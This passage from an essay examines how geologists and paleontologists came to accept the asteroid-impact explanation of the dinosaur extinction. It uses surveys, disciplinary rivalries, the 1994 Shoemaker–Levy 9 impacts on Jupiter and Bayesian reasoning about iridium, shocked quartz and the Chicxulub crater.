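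Browne's poll has the worst non-response, with 200 of the 300 people at the meeting giving no answer on the cause. Only five said that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. For a majority of the meeting to have held that view, 146 of the 200 who gave no answer (73 per cent) would have had to share it, which is hard to believe when only 5 per cent of those who answered did. Brysse suspects that most of those who gave no answer were doubters who did not want to oppose the theory in front of a reporter. If she is right, support was even lower than in the poll.

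Galvin's questionnaire shows how much wording could matter. Six of the twelve paleontologists he surveyed agreed that the impact had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. A later question asked them to complete a sentence giving the cause as impacts, volcanism or something else. Only three chose impacts, and seven left it blank. Someone who believed in several causes could say yes to the first question but had no good answer to the second.

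Brysse avoided this problem by letting people list as many causes as they liked, and 23 of 25 gave an impact some part in the extinction. Many of the people who told Browne in 1985 that the impact was not the cause might also have given it a part if he had offered that option, so nobody can tell how much of the change in answers came from the different question. Only 20 per cent of Brysse's volunteers named impact alone. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with anything from about 9 to 39 per cent of the profession.

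Despite these problems, the evidence supports some fairly modest conclusions. Many paleontologists accepted an impact within about four years of the Berkeley paper, and by 1996 it was hard to find one in Washington who did not. But in the mid-1980s vertebrate paleontologists overwhelmingly rejected the impact as the cause of the extinction, and in 2003 many still thought it insufficient on its own. The news reports fit this. Quick (2004), in *Cataclysmic Agenda or Gradual Demise?*, found the two camps "as polarized as ever", though she was describing a dispute over whether dinosaurs were already declining when the asteroid struck.

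### Which fossils, and which hypothesis

William Glen interviewed the participants for ten years and reported in 1994 that planetary geologists, geochemists and impact specialists had been immediately sympathetic to the whole theory. Most paleontologists rejected or avoided it at first, and most of those who later accepted an impact still denied that it was the main cause of the extinction. Paleontologists' views also varied with the fossils they studied. Specialists in chalky plankton, which had suffered heavy losses, mostly favoured the impact as the cause, while vertebrate specialists were almost unanimously against it.

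The hypothesis a scientist had chosen predicted how they would judge the evidence, including evidence about rival hypotheses, better than their discipline did. Members of the same research team almost always backed the same cause of the extinction. In the cases Glen examined, all but one of the scientists who had published or publicly supported another explanation before 1980 opposed the impact theory when it appeared.

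The early supporters also had their own reasons to like the impact theory. Stephen Jay Gould told Glen that he and the paleontologist David Raup had "predisposing biases" in its favour. Gould had argued that evolution happens in bursts, and Raup was interested in random processes. Dale Russell, almost the only vertebrate paleontologist to welcome the theory, had spent the 1970s arguing that a supernova killed the dinosaurs. He also thought some dinosaurs had been on the way to high intelligence, so he did not need to explain their extinction by inferiority to mammals.

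It is tempting to read Glen's finding as proof that people saw what they wanted to see. Some of it may be, but his summary gives no numbers, and the influence could also run the other way, since a scientist who finds the evidence for an impact convincing will naturally adopt the impact hypothesis. Prior beliefs should also affect how far anyone trusts a doubtful result. Suppose that a laboratory would report a trace of an impact 90 per cent of the time if there had been one, and 5 per cent of the time, by mistake, if there had not. For someone who starts at even odds, the probability that a positive report is a mistake is:

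0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 5 per cent

For a colleague who starts at odds of 1 to 100 against an impact, it is:

(100 × 0.05) / (1 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.05) ≈ 85 per cent

Both have reasoned correctly, but they disagree completely about whether to believe the laboratory. More independent measurements should bring them into agreement.

Glen also recorded habits that are harder to defend. Speakers and authors on both sides almost always relied on out-of-date data or left out contrary evidence, and nobody gave the opposing view equal space. Nearly all scientists took a side, however little they knew. By 1994 there were more than 2,500 publications and hardly anyone could keep up, so most people looked to one or two senior figures in their own camp. A poll of several hundred scientists in such a field may therefore contain far fewer independent judgements.

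### Why vertebrate paleontologists held out

The simplest explanation for the resistance is that vertebrate paleontologists knew of evidence against the extinction claim that physicists did not. According to a 1988 letter in Physics Today, the number of dinosaur genera in North America fell by more than half in the last 11 million years of the Cretaceous, and most paleontologists thought the decline was real. The Signor–Lipps effect weakened much of that evidence. Still, the split that Glen found closely matched the fossils people studied. Those who worked on plankton saw a sharp break and tended to accept the extinction claim, while those who worked on dinosaurs saw an apparent decline and rejected it.

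The two camps were also asking different questions. As Brysse describes it, the Berkeley team wanted to know whether there had been an impact and what it had done, so species that died out earlier were irrelevant to them. Paleontologists wanted to explain the whole pattern of losses near the end of the Cretaceous, so they could not ignore the early ones. Walter Alvarez once described how he thought the evidence should pass from chemists to geologists and then to paleontologists, who would check whether the extinctions coincided with the iridium and then work out which effect of the impact had killed which animals. His scheme had no step for paleontologists to ask whether something else was responsible.

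In 1981 a compromise between the two sides briefly seemed possible. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon calculated that the dust would have blocked sunlight for months, not years, and the Berkeley team accepted his correction. Paleontologists were relieved, since they had thought years of darkness would have killed far more than the fossils showed. Richard Kerr, a reporter for *Science*, suggested that a short darkness could account for the deaths at sea while the dinosaurs declined for other reasons. Luis Alvarez continued to maintain that the impact had killed the dinosaurs too.

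The unfamiliar chemistry only partly explains the resistance to the impact hypothesis. It may have made geologists hesitate over the iridium before 1984, but Brysse found that vertebrate paleontologists generally deferred to the chemists on the iridium. Their objections concerned the extinction, where the evidence came from their own field.

Uniformitarianism by itself is also a weak explanation for geologists' resistance to the impact hypothesis. Olsen wrote in 1986 that most geologists and biologists had never denied that unusual events could play some part in the history of life. J. David Archibald called the charge of blind uniformitarianism a straw man. Brysse argues that the doctrine can hardly have had an unquestioned hold on geologists, since so many of them named it as the obstacle from the start of the dispute.

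She thinks a different assumption mattered more. Many paleontologists saw extinction as a constructive process that removed poorly adapted species and made room for better ones. No animal could have adapted to an event that came once in 100 million years, so surviving an impact would have been a matter of luck. Mammals would then owe their success to an accident. This idea was uncomfortable for people who studied how one group of vertebrates replaced another, though they could still have had good reasons to resist it.

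Some of the general objections contradicted each other. Paleontologists complained that the theory invoked an exotic cause when ordinary ones would do, and also that it was far too simple for so complicated an event. Raup had heard both arguments often and thought neither was evidence. Brysse goes further, concluding that scientific objections often masked theoretical and social ones. She may be right about some people, but that is hard to establish from what they published. The absence of dinosaur bones from three metres of rock at Hell Creek was a real observation, whatever anyone's motives for citing it.

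### Outsiders, insults and headlines

Geologists had some reason to be wary of physicists. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the cooling rate of a molten Earth that the planet was only 20 to 40 million years old. Geologists reluctantly accepted this, although the rocks seemed to have taken much longer to form. Kelvin was wrong, partly because he did not know about radioactive heat. Geophysicists later declared it physically impossible for continents to move as Alfred Wegener proposed. Glen thinks this history made Earth scientists expect the Berkeley physicist to be wrong too.

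Vertebrate paleontologists mostly accepted that an impact had happened, which physical scientists were qualified to judge, but rejected the claim that it caused the extinction, which they saw as a question for paleontology. If distrust of outsiders had been the main reason for their resistance, they should have rejected both. Their resistance looks more like a defence of their expertise, or their territory, than a general suspicion of physics.

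Luis Alvarez was blunt with paleontologists. In 1983 he wrote that a physicist can react instantly to evidence that destroys a theory, but that he was finding this was not true of every science. Van Valen replied in *Catastrophes, expectations, and the evidence* that Alvarez seemed to have "no respect for the real contrary evidence". To show that his team had considered every side of the problem, Alvarez mentioned that Helen Michel had collected rocks in Montana, where her husband had tripped over a *Triceratops* skull. In a *New York Times* interview in January 1988, he said that paleontologists were "not very good scientists" and "more like stamp collectors". He also dismissed his Berkeley colleague William Clemens as incompetent.

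The worst of these insults came too late to explain the polls, because Browne had found almost no support for the extinction claim among vertebrate paleontologists more than two years before the interview. The insults did not create the opposition, but they may have hardened it and made later concessions awkward.

Some opponents said their views had hurt their careers. The volcanist Dewey McLean told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that he and others had come under heavy political pressure at their universities and that his opposition had put his tenure at risk. Browne and the Dartmouth critic Charles Officer also reported that doubters had trouble publishing, winning grants or finding jobs. These are mostly complaints from one side, but if even some are accurate, published opinion would have overstated how much scientists agreed.

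In 1990 Walter Alvarez tried to make peace by proposing that scientists stop ranking their disciplines and instead arrange them on a spectrum, from the mathematically sophisticated to the descriptively complex. Brysse points out that Alvarez's spectrum put the sciences in the same order as the old ranking, with physics near the top and paleontology well below it.

The press took up the theory enthusiastically. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, the dispute reached the editorial pages of the *New York Times* twice, and *Time* put it on the cover. The sociologist Elisabeth Clemens argued that the debate grew out of a popular question, what suddenly killed the dinosaurs, and that supporters of the impact theory resisted attempts to replace it with a more complicated one. In her account, better press coverage and higher status then allowed physical scientists to dismiss the training of specialists.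 She is William Clemens's daughter and so had a personal connection to the dispute, but her point about the question is a good one. The question assumed that the extinction was sudden, and it drew attention to dinosaurs when the strongest fossil evidence for a sudden extinction came from plankton.

Dinosaur specialists contributed little to the debate in *Science*. Brysse found 222 pieces about the extinction or related events published there between 1980 and 2002. Of their 335 authors, 28 were vertebrate paleontologists, who wrote or co-wrote about one piece in eight. Most of the specialists seem to have chosen to stay out of the argument, rather than being kept out by editors who favoured the other side. Even the *Journal of Vertebrate Paleontology* carried only eight relevant articles in the same period.

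Press coverage can explain why other scientists and the public took up the extinction claim so quickly, but it does not explain well why paleontologists resisted it. Newspapers also did not consistently favour the impact hypothesis. *In Extinction Debate, Dinosaurs and Science Writers are the Losers* complains that journalists reported the accepted view and then gave each new dissenting paper just as much prominence.

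### Did the doubters simply retire?

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Brysse saw a hint of this in her survey, where people still in training were more likely to support the impact as sole cause. Three of the nine respondents without a doctorate held that view, compared with two of the sixteen who had a doctorate. This difference could easily be due to chance. If the five supporters had been distributed at random among the 25 respondents, three or more would have been in the smaller group about 23 per cent of the time.

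Planck's principle, that a new theory wins because its opponents die rather than change their minds, fits the impact claim badly. Glen says the great majority of paleontologists rejected or avoided the theory in 1980. In a 1984 survey, 58 per cent of the paleontologists and *Paleobiology* subscribers who chose one of the statements offered accepted an impact. If a career lasts about 36 years, only one scientist in nine would have retired in those four years. Even allowing for people who had no opinion at first, most of the shift must have come from scientists who were still working.

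The ages of the people involved do not fit the principle either. Luis Alvarez turned 69 in the week after the 1980 paper appeared. His former student Richard Muller understood his impatience once he realised that most of the paleontologists who disputed the theory would outlive Alvarez. Doctors found in 1987 that Alvarez had terminal cancer, and he died the following year, before anyone had identified the crater.

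The replacement of older scientists by younger ones may have mattered more for the extinction claim, which took decades to win general acceptance. William Clemens still had not changed his mind by January 2003, when he told Brysse that his field's main contribution had been to "tenaciously resist the innate reductionism of physical scientists". But Peter Ward changed his mind about the ammonites within a few years, after finding more of them. The polls did not follow the same people over time, so they cannot show how many held out like Clemens or changed their minds like Ward.

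Studies of other sciences give the principle limited support. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied British scientists' response to Darwin's theory and found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted evolution. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported in 2019 that after leading life scientists died early, their former collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. This second result fits Glen's view that a few senior figures held power in the extinction dispute, but it concerns who enters a field and doesn't show whether the people already there change their minds.

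### Did fear of nuclear war make the theory believable?

The vertebrate paleontologist David Fastovsky asked why the impact theory caught on when it came with no new data on how fast the dinosaurs had died. He answered that people were ready for it. The film *Star Wars* came out in 1977, and in the 1980s people gave its name to President Reagan's plan for defence against nuclear missiles, so destruction from the sky was already a familiar idea. In *Catastrophic Thinking* (2020), the historian David Sepkoski argues more broadly that the way people understand extinction depends on how secure they think their own species is, and that the nuclear standoff of the Cold War led them to see extinction as a looming catastrophe rather than a slow natural process.

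Perkins argues that fear of war let scientists take the idea of an impact seriously, which he calls "cultural readiness". He does not claim that this fear was evidence for an impact. He mainly compares de Laubenfels's impact theory, which drew little interest in 1956, with the Berkeley team's, which drew wide interest in 1980.

That comparison changes two things, because the Berkeley team had iridium as well as a more anxious public. A fairer test would use impact theories proposed after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Sepkoski treats as a turning point, but before the iridium was found, and there were at least two. In 1970 the paleontologist Digby McLaren blamed an impact for an older mass extinction, in the Devonian period, and in 1973 Harold Urey proposed that a comet had ended the Cretaceous. Urey had a Nobel Prize and McLaren was a respected specialist. Raup says McLaren's idea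 was still "unthinkable" to other scientists, and Urey's had little more success. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that fear of nuclear war was not enough to get an impact theory accepted without a physical trace of the impact.

The Cold War theory also does not easily explain why paleontologists and geophysicists, who lived through the same Cold War, disagreed sharply about the extinction. Germany was on the front line, yet in 1984 German paleontologists were the group most likely to deny that there had been an impact. The missile defence plan dates from 1983, so it cannot have helped the impact theory at the start.

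Perkins thinks anxiety about nuclear war probably did the most to make scientists willing to consider a catastrophe. New knowledge of craters on Earth and other planets is at least as plausible an influence, and it better explains why planetary scientists were among the first to be persuaded. Culture is more convincing as an explanation for why the theory attracted so much attention, and perhaps for how quickly so many people started working on it.

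## What did the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 add?

In July 1994 astronomers watched a large impact on another planet for the first time, as pieces of the broken comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter over six days. Nobody had seen what a large impact does to a planet's atmosphere before, and models of the K–Pg impact relied on assumptions about those effects. The Jupiter impacts added no evidence from Earth's rocks, which geologists had already used to link the Chicxulub crater to the K–Pg boundary.

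Carolyn Shoemaker found the comet on 24 March 1993, on a photographic plate that she, her husband Eugene and David Levy had taken at Palomar Observatory in California. Harrington, de Pater and colleagues (2004) reconstruct its history in *Lessons from Shoemaker-Levy 9 about Jupiter and Planetary Impacts*. Jupiter probably captured the comet around 1929. On 7 July 1992 the comet, then only 1.5 to 2 kilometres across, passed so close to Jupiter that the planet's gravity pulled it apart. On 22 May 1993 astronomers predicted that the pieces would hit Jupiter, which gave observers almost 14 months to prepare.

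At least 16 pieces of the comet struck Jupiter between 16 and 22 July 1994, at about 61 kilometres per second. They landed just beyond the edge of the planet as seen from Earth, so only the Galileo spacecraft, on its way to Jupiter, had a direct view. But the plumes rose high enough to be seen over the edge, and Jupiter's rotation soon brought the impact sites into view. Dark debris from the largest impacts reached about 13,000 kilometres from the impact sites, slightly more than the diameter of the Earth. USGS's *Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 at Jupiter* (1995) describes the dark marks as the most easily seen features ever recorded on Jupiter.

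### What astronomers had expected

Before the crash, Takata, Ahrens and colleagues simulated the impacts on a computer. In *Impact of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 on Jupiter*, they forecast plumes about 3,000 kilometres high and a total energy of 10²⁹ to 10³¹ ergs.

Others expected to see almost nothing. NASA's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense* recounts that Heidi Hammel, who led the visible-light observations with the Hubble Space Telescope, doubted that Hubble would show anything because the comet was so small beside Jupiter. Some comet specialists argued that a comet that broke up so easily was probably a loose heap of snowballs, so Jupiter's gravity would pull each piece apart again on its way in. The snowballs would then burn up separately, high in the atmosphere. Each might explode with about 30 megatons, whereas others had predicted 100,000 megatons for a whole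 piece.

Those specialists were right that the comet was small and weak, but the impacts were still enormous. At the time, Eugene Shoemaker put the largest at six million megatons, according to Scientific American's *The Comet That Battered Jupiter, and Shook Congress*. Later estimates were much lower. *A simple model for the light curve* (Zahnle and Mac Low, 1995) calculated from the brightness of fragment R's well-observed impact that the fragment was about half a kilometre wide.

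| Estimate | Object | Energy in ergs | Megatons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takata and colleagues, before the impacts | Whole comet | 10²⁹ to 10³¹ | 2.4 million to 240 million |
| Shoemaker, 1994 | Largest fragment | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 6 million |
| Zahnle and Mac Low, 1995 | Fragment R | 6 × 10²⁶ | 14,000 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2004 | Whole comet | 2 × 10²⁸ | 480,000 |

According to one estimate in the 2004 review, the largest fragment carried 40 per cent of the comet's mass. Its energy would then have been about 190,000 megatons, a thirtieth of Shoemaker's figure but more than seven times the combined yield of the world's nuclear weapons at their peak.

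The forecast of plume heights was much more accurate than the forecast of energy. But Hubble saw plumes from four impacts of very different sizes, and Hammel (2019) recalls in *What the Shoemaker-Levy 9 Impact Taught Us* that, contrary to predictions, they all rose to the same height. Plume height was therefore a poor guide to fragment size. Researchers who worked backwards from the heights calculated that the fragments were about two kilometres wide and that the total energy was some 60 times the later figure.

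Crawford's *Models of fragment penetration and fireball evolution* offers an explanation for why the plumes reached the same height. If the visible top of each plume came from one layer of the atmosphere, any fragment that went at least 30 kilometres below that layer would throw the top to the same height. Harrington and colleagues still considered the question open ten years after the impacts.

### Heat from falling debris

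The plumes were relevant to the K–Pg extinction because of the heat they produced when they fell back. Each fragment left a channel of very hot gas in the atmosphere, and the gas shot back up the channel into space. As it expanded there, its heat turned into motion and it cooled to below −220°C. When the material fell back, its motion turned into heat again, over an area thousands of kilometres wide. At many infrared wavelengths, the glow from this heating outshone the whole of Jupiter.

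The timing fits debris that simply flew up and fell back. With a launch speed of 12 kilometres per second and Jupiter's gravity of about 0.024 kilometres per second squared:

height = v²/2g = 12² / (2 × 0.024) = 3,000 km

time in flight = 2v/g = (2 × 12) / 0.024 = 1,000 seconds

Observers measured plumes 2,300 to 3,100 kilometres high and saw a final flare about 1,000 seconds after impact.

In 1990 Jay Melosh and his colleagues, including Kevin Zahnle, proposed that debris from the K–Pg impact heated Earth's atmosphere in this way and set off wildfires around the world. Zahnle and Mac Low used what they call a closely analogous method for Jupiter, and it reproduced the brightness of fragment R's impact fairly well. They adjusted the fragment's size, the speed of the debris and the amount of dust to fit the observations, so this was not a blind test. Crawford writes that nobody had anticipated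 how strong the infrared glow would be, although it was consistent with earlier theory. Even so, falling debris had heated a planet's atmosphere on a scale that people had only calculated before. In *Shoemaker-Levy 9 and plume-forming collisions on Earth*, Boslough and Crawford applied similar models to Earth and found that an impact of only three megatons should produce a plume that rises and collapses in the same way.

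The comet did not show how much heat an impact would send to the ground on Earth. Telescopes recorded the heat that left Jupiter, whereas dinosaurs would have felt the heat that went down. The model for Jupiter assumes that the hot layer radiates equally in both directions, and Jupiter has no ground where anyone could check this. The debris on Jupiter also fell around each impact site, while global fires on Earth would need hot debris to fall almost everywhere. Although the comet did not demonstrate such a wide spread, it is easier on Earth, where material thrown up at slightly less than the escape speed of 11.2 kilometres per second can travel right around the planet.

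Fine dust strongly affected how much heat the falling debris gave off on Jupiter, and it may have done so on Earth. Zahnle and Mac Low found that debris landing at less than about 4.5 kilometres per second was nearly transparent and gave off little infrared light, whereas faster debris heated the gas enough to make soot, which glowed. In Brandon Johnson's model of the K–Pg impact, fine dust made the heat at the surface 3.5 times as intense, according to AGU's *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs' world on fire* (2026). Observations of Jupiter confirm that falling debris gets hot, but how much heat reached the ground on Earth depends on how much dust the Chicxulub impact made, which researchers were still debating in 2026.

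The comet also gave some support to the idea that darkness after an impact could cause extinctions. Jupiter's winds smeared out the dark marks within days, but Harrington and colleagues report that the finest particles stayed in the planet's stratosphere for years. Earth's atmosphere has a different composition and circulation, so such particles may stay up for a different length of time here. But the comet did show that an impact can make particles small enough to stay up long after the larger debris has fallen.

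### Did it change geologists' minds?

The week of televised explosions probably came too late to have ended geologists' doubts about impacts. Glen, the historian of the dispute, wrote for a conference in February 1994, five months before the crash, that most Earth scientists were already convinced of at least one impact at the K–Pg boundary. This was his own judgement, not the result of a poll. At the same conference, the Shoemakers presented *The Crash of P/Shoemaker-Levy 9 into Jupiter*, a preview of the event and its implications for Earth.

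Geologists who say the comet converted them are hard to find. The people who describe it as a shock are mostly astronomers and officials talking about the danger of future impacts. Hammel called it "a sort of punch in the gut" that showed how important it was to watch for objects near Earth. Davis, in *Cosmic Dancers on History's Stage*, regards 1994 as something of a watershed in public awareness but thinks many geologists had great difficulty accepting the lesson. Some geologists may have changed their minds without saying so. All 12 paleontologists in Galvin's late 1996 survey accepted an impact, but nobody had asked them the same question just before July 1994.

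How far the comet should have moved a geologist depends on what that person already believed about impacts in general. For a geologist who accepted the astronomers' rate of one K–Pg-sized impact per 100 million years, one more collision on a different planet was hardly news. Suppose that a colleague thought there was only a 1 in 100 chance that the astronomers were right, and that otherwise such impacts no longer happened at all. The astronomers' rate gives a 1 per cent chance of an impact in the million years around the boundary, so the colleague's prior would be:

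0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

The crash on Jupiter could raise this person's prior to 1 in 100 at most, and only if it completely convinced them that the astronomers were right. The comet was much smaller than the Chicxulub asteroid, and Jupiter is a far larger target than Earth with much stronger gravity, so the impact rate there is weak evidence of the rate here. The rate for Jupiter is itself uncertain. Harrington and colleagues estimated that a comet of this size arrives every few centuries, but observers saw further impacts in 2009 and 2010. *Plume Development of the Shoemaker-Levy 9 Comet Impact* (2011) takes those impacts as a sign that collisions with Jupiter are much more frequent than people had thought.

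A hundredfold rise could have mattered a great deal in 1980. If the trace found by then was 1,000 times as probable with an impact as without one, the rise would have taken the doubter from about 9 per cent confidence to 91 per cent. By 1994 geologists had the iridium, the shocked quartz, the Haitian glass and a crater of the right age. If this evidence together was a million times as probable with an impact as without one, the doubter should have been 99 per cent confident before the first fragment hit Jupiter, so the comet could add little to the case for an impact.

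It did even less for the extinction claim, because no observation of Jupiter could change the position of a dinosaur bone in Montana.

By 1994, according to Glen, many Earth scientists were inclined to accept the idea that several objects had struck Earth. Shoemaker–Levy 9 was a real example of several pieces striking a planet almost together, and broken comets like it may explain the lines of craters on some of Jupiter's moons. But all its pieces arrived within a week, far too close together in time to explain extinctions that happened in steps.

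### Congress and the search for asteroids

The effect on policy is easier to see, although the campaign for a search began before anyone found the comet. In 1992 a NASA workshop proposed the Spaceguard Survey, an international telescope search for asteroids and comets that might hit Earth. In the year before the crash, an Air Force team led by Lindley Johnson was trying to persuade its commanders to track such objects. In February 1994 a military satellite detected a large explosion over the ocean. According to Davis, aircraft found no unusual radiation, and intelligence experts concluded that a piece of an asteroid had blown up in the atmosphere. A later estimate put the blast at 200 kilotons.

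Government efforts to find dangerous asteroids and comets sped up after the comet hit Jupiter. A House committee asked NASA to find and track objects that could cross Earth's orbit and cause mass extinctions. Congress chartered a working group led by Eugene Shoemaker, which reported on 1 June 1995. *Ice And Stone 2020 Week 23* (Hale, 2020) lists comprehensive sky surveys among the group's main recommendations. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre wide, and NASA had done so by the end of 2010. According to Scientific American, none of the known asteroids of that size is likely to threaten Earth for centuries.

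NASA's next goal was to find 90 per cent of the asteroids between 140 metres and one kilometre wide. It was about a third of the way there in 2019, and the search continues in 2026. Planetary defence, a term that NASA says did not exist before the comet, now also includes changing an asteroid's course. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

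NASA gives the comet much of the credit for the 1998 goal, along with lobbying by Shoemaker and other scientists. That seems fair, but the Spaceguard proposal shows that scientists would have kept asking for a search without the comet. The comet probably brought forward a programme that already had supporters and a plan.

The public and officials had good reason to react more strongly than geologists did. Most of them had never read about shocked quartz or argon dates, so they learned much more from the pictures of Jupiter. The pictures also made the danger easier to imagine. Clark Chapman, in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, writes that the tiny probabilities and huge consequences of impacts "tax our intuition" because they lie so far outside anyone's experience. He adds that how people perceive the risk has no bearing on whether such impacts happened in the past. Officials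 deciding whether to pay for a search also needed to know whether large objects still hit planets, rather than what had killed the dinosaurs, which was the geologists' question. The July 1994 impacts showed beyond doubt that large objects still do.

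## Which kinds of evidence overcame the doubts?

By the time the comet hit Jupiter, most Earth scientists already accepted that an asteroid had struck at the K–Pg boundary. The evidence that persuaded them was iridium, shocked quartz and a crater. Philosophers of science disagree about why this evidence was so strong. One account is that it included a smoking gun, a trace that decisively favours one explanation over its rivals. The other is that it showed consilience, which is agreement between lines of evidence that rest on different assumptions.

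### The case for a smoking gun

In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, the philosopher Carol Cleland (2002) describes how geologists test a claim about an event they cannot repeat in a laboratory. They start with puzzling traces, propose rival explanations, and then search for a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. Cleland calls this trace a smoking gun. It supports one explanation only over the rivals already proposed, so a new rival or a new finding can overturn the conclusion.

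In her account, iridium narrowed the many explanations of the extinction to two, because only an impact or volcanoes could plausibly have put so much of it in a thin layer. Shocked quartz was then decisive evidence against volcanoes. Geologists went on to look for the crater, but she thinks most of them no longer needed it to be convinced.

Iridium displaced some ideas without being evidence against them. An epidemic could have killed the dinosaurs shortly before the asteroid arrived. Cleland (2013), in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, explains that paleontologists stopped taking that possibility seriously because an impact or eruptions accounted for more of the evidence. This is reasonable up to a point, since there is no need to suppose an epidemic that left no trace when there are signs of something else that could have killed the dinosaurs. But it assumes that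 the impact was deadly enough, which iridium could not show.

She also thinks that predictions matter less in geology than in laboratory science, because most of them are too vague to be proved wrong. When Peter Ward found almost no ammonites near the boundary at Zumaya, he could look elsewhere along the coast, and finding none there would not have refuted the impact theory either. Her point is fair for ammonites but less so for iridium. The Berkeley team had predicted iridium wherever the boundary layer survived, and geologists reported it at nearly forty sites within two years. Its absence from most of those sites would have been strong evidence against the theory.

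### The case for independent routes

Forber and Griffith (2011) reply in *Historical Reconstruction* that no single trace can establish an impact on its own. To infer an asteroid impact from iridium, a geologist has to assume that the iridium has not moved since it was deposited, that the asteroid resembled known meteorites, and that volcanoes could not have supplied the metal. If any of these assumptions fails, so does the inference. The discovery of iridium in Hawaiian volcanic gas in 1983 cast doubt on the third assumption.

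Forber and Griffith think the evidence was strong because several lines of evidence gave the same size, date and place for the impact. Different mistaken assumptions should not produce the same answer, so agreement is evidence that the assumptions are sound. This idea comes from William Whewell. Forber and Griffith judge two lines of evidence to be more independent the fewer assumptions they share.

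The asteroid's size is their main example. Experiments and simulations suggest that a crater on Earth is about twenty times as wide as the object that made it, so for Chicxulub:

180 km / 20 = 9 km

The Berkeley team had estimated the asteroid's diameter at 10 ± 4 kilometres. Its estimates from iridium and from clay both relied on the fraction of Krakatoa's debris that reached the stratosphere. If the true fraction were half as large, both diameters would rise by 26 per cent (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26) and would still agree. The crater estimate uses neither Krakatoa nor the boundary layer, so its agreement with the Berkeley figure is stronger evidence, although the Berkeley range was wide.

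The match in dates is more impressive, because the ages of the crater and the Haitian glass agreed to within about 100,000 years. The matches in size and date also helped geologists determine whether one object had struck or several at once, which they could not tell from the boundary layer.

### Which account fits the order of events?

For the impact claim, the order in which evidence appeared and opinion changed favours Cleland. In 1980 the only figures that agreed were the four size estimates, which were far from independent. Better independent lines of evidence came from the crater between 1991 and 1993, but most people who chose a statement in the 1984 poll already accepted an impact. Bohor published the shocked quartz evidence only that year, so iridium had probably already persuaded many of them.

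Forber and Griffith could accept all this, because they set out to explain why the evidence is strong now, not why people accepted the impact hypothesis at the time. In their view, people call a trace a smoking gun when it happens to turn up just as many scientists are close to being convinced. Their account also explains why the Hawaiian gas did little lasting harm to the impact hypothesis, since it weakened the argument from iridium but not the argument from quartz.

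Neither account fits the extinction claim as neatly. No single trace persuaded the paleontologists. Cleland credits Ward's ammonites, the sudden change in plankton, and the shift from fossil pollen to fern spores at the boundary. Ferns quickly colonise devastated land, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted in 1980. She concludes that a smoking gun may consist of a large and varied body of evidence, but this makes the term mean almost the same as consilience. Forber and Griffith object that her account also leaves out how the pieces of evidence support one another.

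She says this evidence won over most paleontologists. That is too strong if it means they came to think the impact was enough by itself to cause the extinctions, since most of Brysse's volunteers still named other causes as well.

### A worked example for the impact

Bayes' rule can show how much each trace might have contributed. The starting odds are about 1 to 100, based on the astronomers' rate of one 10-kilometre impact per 100 million years. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratios for iridium and shocked quartz, so those in the table are assumed.

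The missing crater also needs a ratio. According to Forber and Griffith, oceanic crust covered nearly two-thirds of the planet at the time, and nearly a quarter of that crust has since sunk back into the mantle. The chance that the crater no longer existed was therefore about 17 per cent. Suppose that geologists would have found half of all surviving craters of this size by 1990 (an assumed figure). The chance of their having no crater, even if there had been an impact, was:

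0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5 ≈ 0.58

Without an impact they were almost certain to have no crater of the right age, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.58.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an impact | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of impacts only | none | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Iridium, as it looked in 1980 | 100 (assumed) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Iridium, after the Hawaiian discovery | 20 in place of 100 (assumed) | 1 to 5 | 17% |
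| Shocked quartz added | 500 (assumed) | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| Still no crater in 1990 | 0.58 (partly assumed) | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| Crater of matching age, in place of no crater | 500 (from the dates) | 50,000 to 1 | 99.998% |

The last ratio assumes that an unrelated crater could have formed at any time in the past 100 million years.

With these numbers, the evidence needed to overcome a geologist's doubts depends on the odds that geologist started with. A geologist who trusted the astronomers' rate hardly needed the crater. But a colleague who started at odds of 1 to 1,000,000 would still have been at 1 to 100 after the iridium and quartz, and the crater would have raised those odds to 5 to 1.

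The order of discovery doesn't change the final odds, but it affects which trace looks decisive. If Bohor had found the quartz in 1979, it would have raised the odds from 1:100 to 5:1. Iridium would then have raised them to 100:1, and people might have called the iridium decisive.

### When ratios can be multiplied

Multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only if the traces are independent, meaning that under either hypothesis, finding one makes the other no more or less likely. The general rule is:

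ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B once A is known

Take iridium and platinum in the same clay. Assume that if volcanoes had enriched the clay in iridium, there would be a 90 per cent chance that they had enriched it in platinum too, and that the figure for an impact is 95 per cent. Once the iridium is known, the ratio for platinum is only:

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

Giving platinum its own ratio of 20, as for iridium, would overstate the evidence about nineteenfold. The precise proportions of several metals add more evidence than platinum does, because a volcano is less likely to reproduce them.

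The nearly forty iridium sites raise the same problem. Suppose local currents had a 1 in 10 chance of enriching the boundary bed at any one place. The chance of this happening independently at forty places is 1 in 10⁴⁰, so the sites rule out local accidents. They are much weaker evidence against a worldwide cause, such as eruptions or a change in seawater, which could enrich many sites at once. Forber and Griffith make this distinction and point out that geologists needed other kinds of evidence against those causes.

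Shocked quartz was evidence of that kind. Bohor had objected that the volcanoes that give off iridium contain almost no quartz, so a volcanic explanation of the iridium would not help explain the quartz. The table can multiply the ratios for the two traces because they are independent in this way. Their independence also brings the two philosophical accounts closer together, since it is largely why the pair, which Cleland calls a smoking gun, was such strong evidence.

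### A worked example for the extinction

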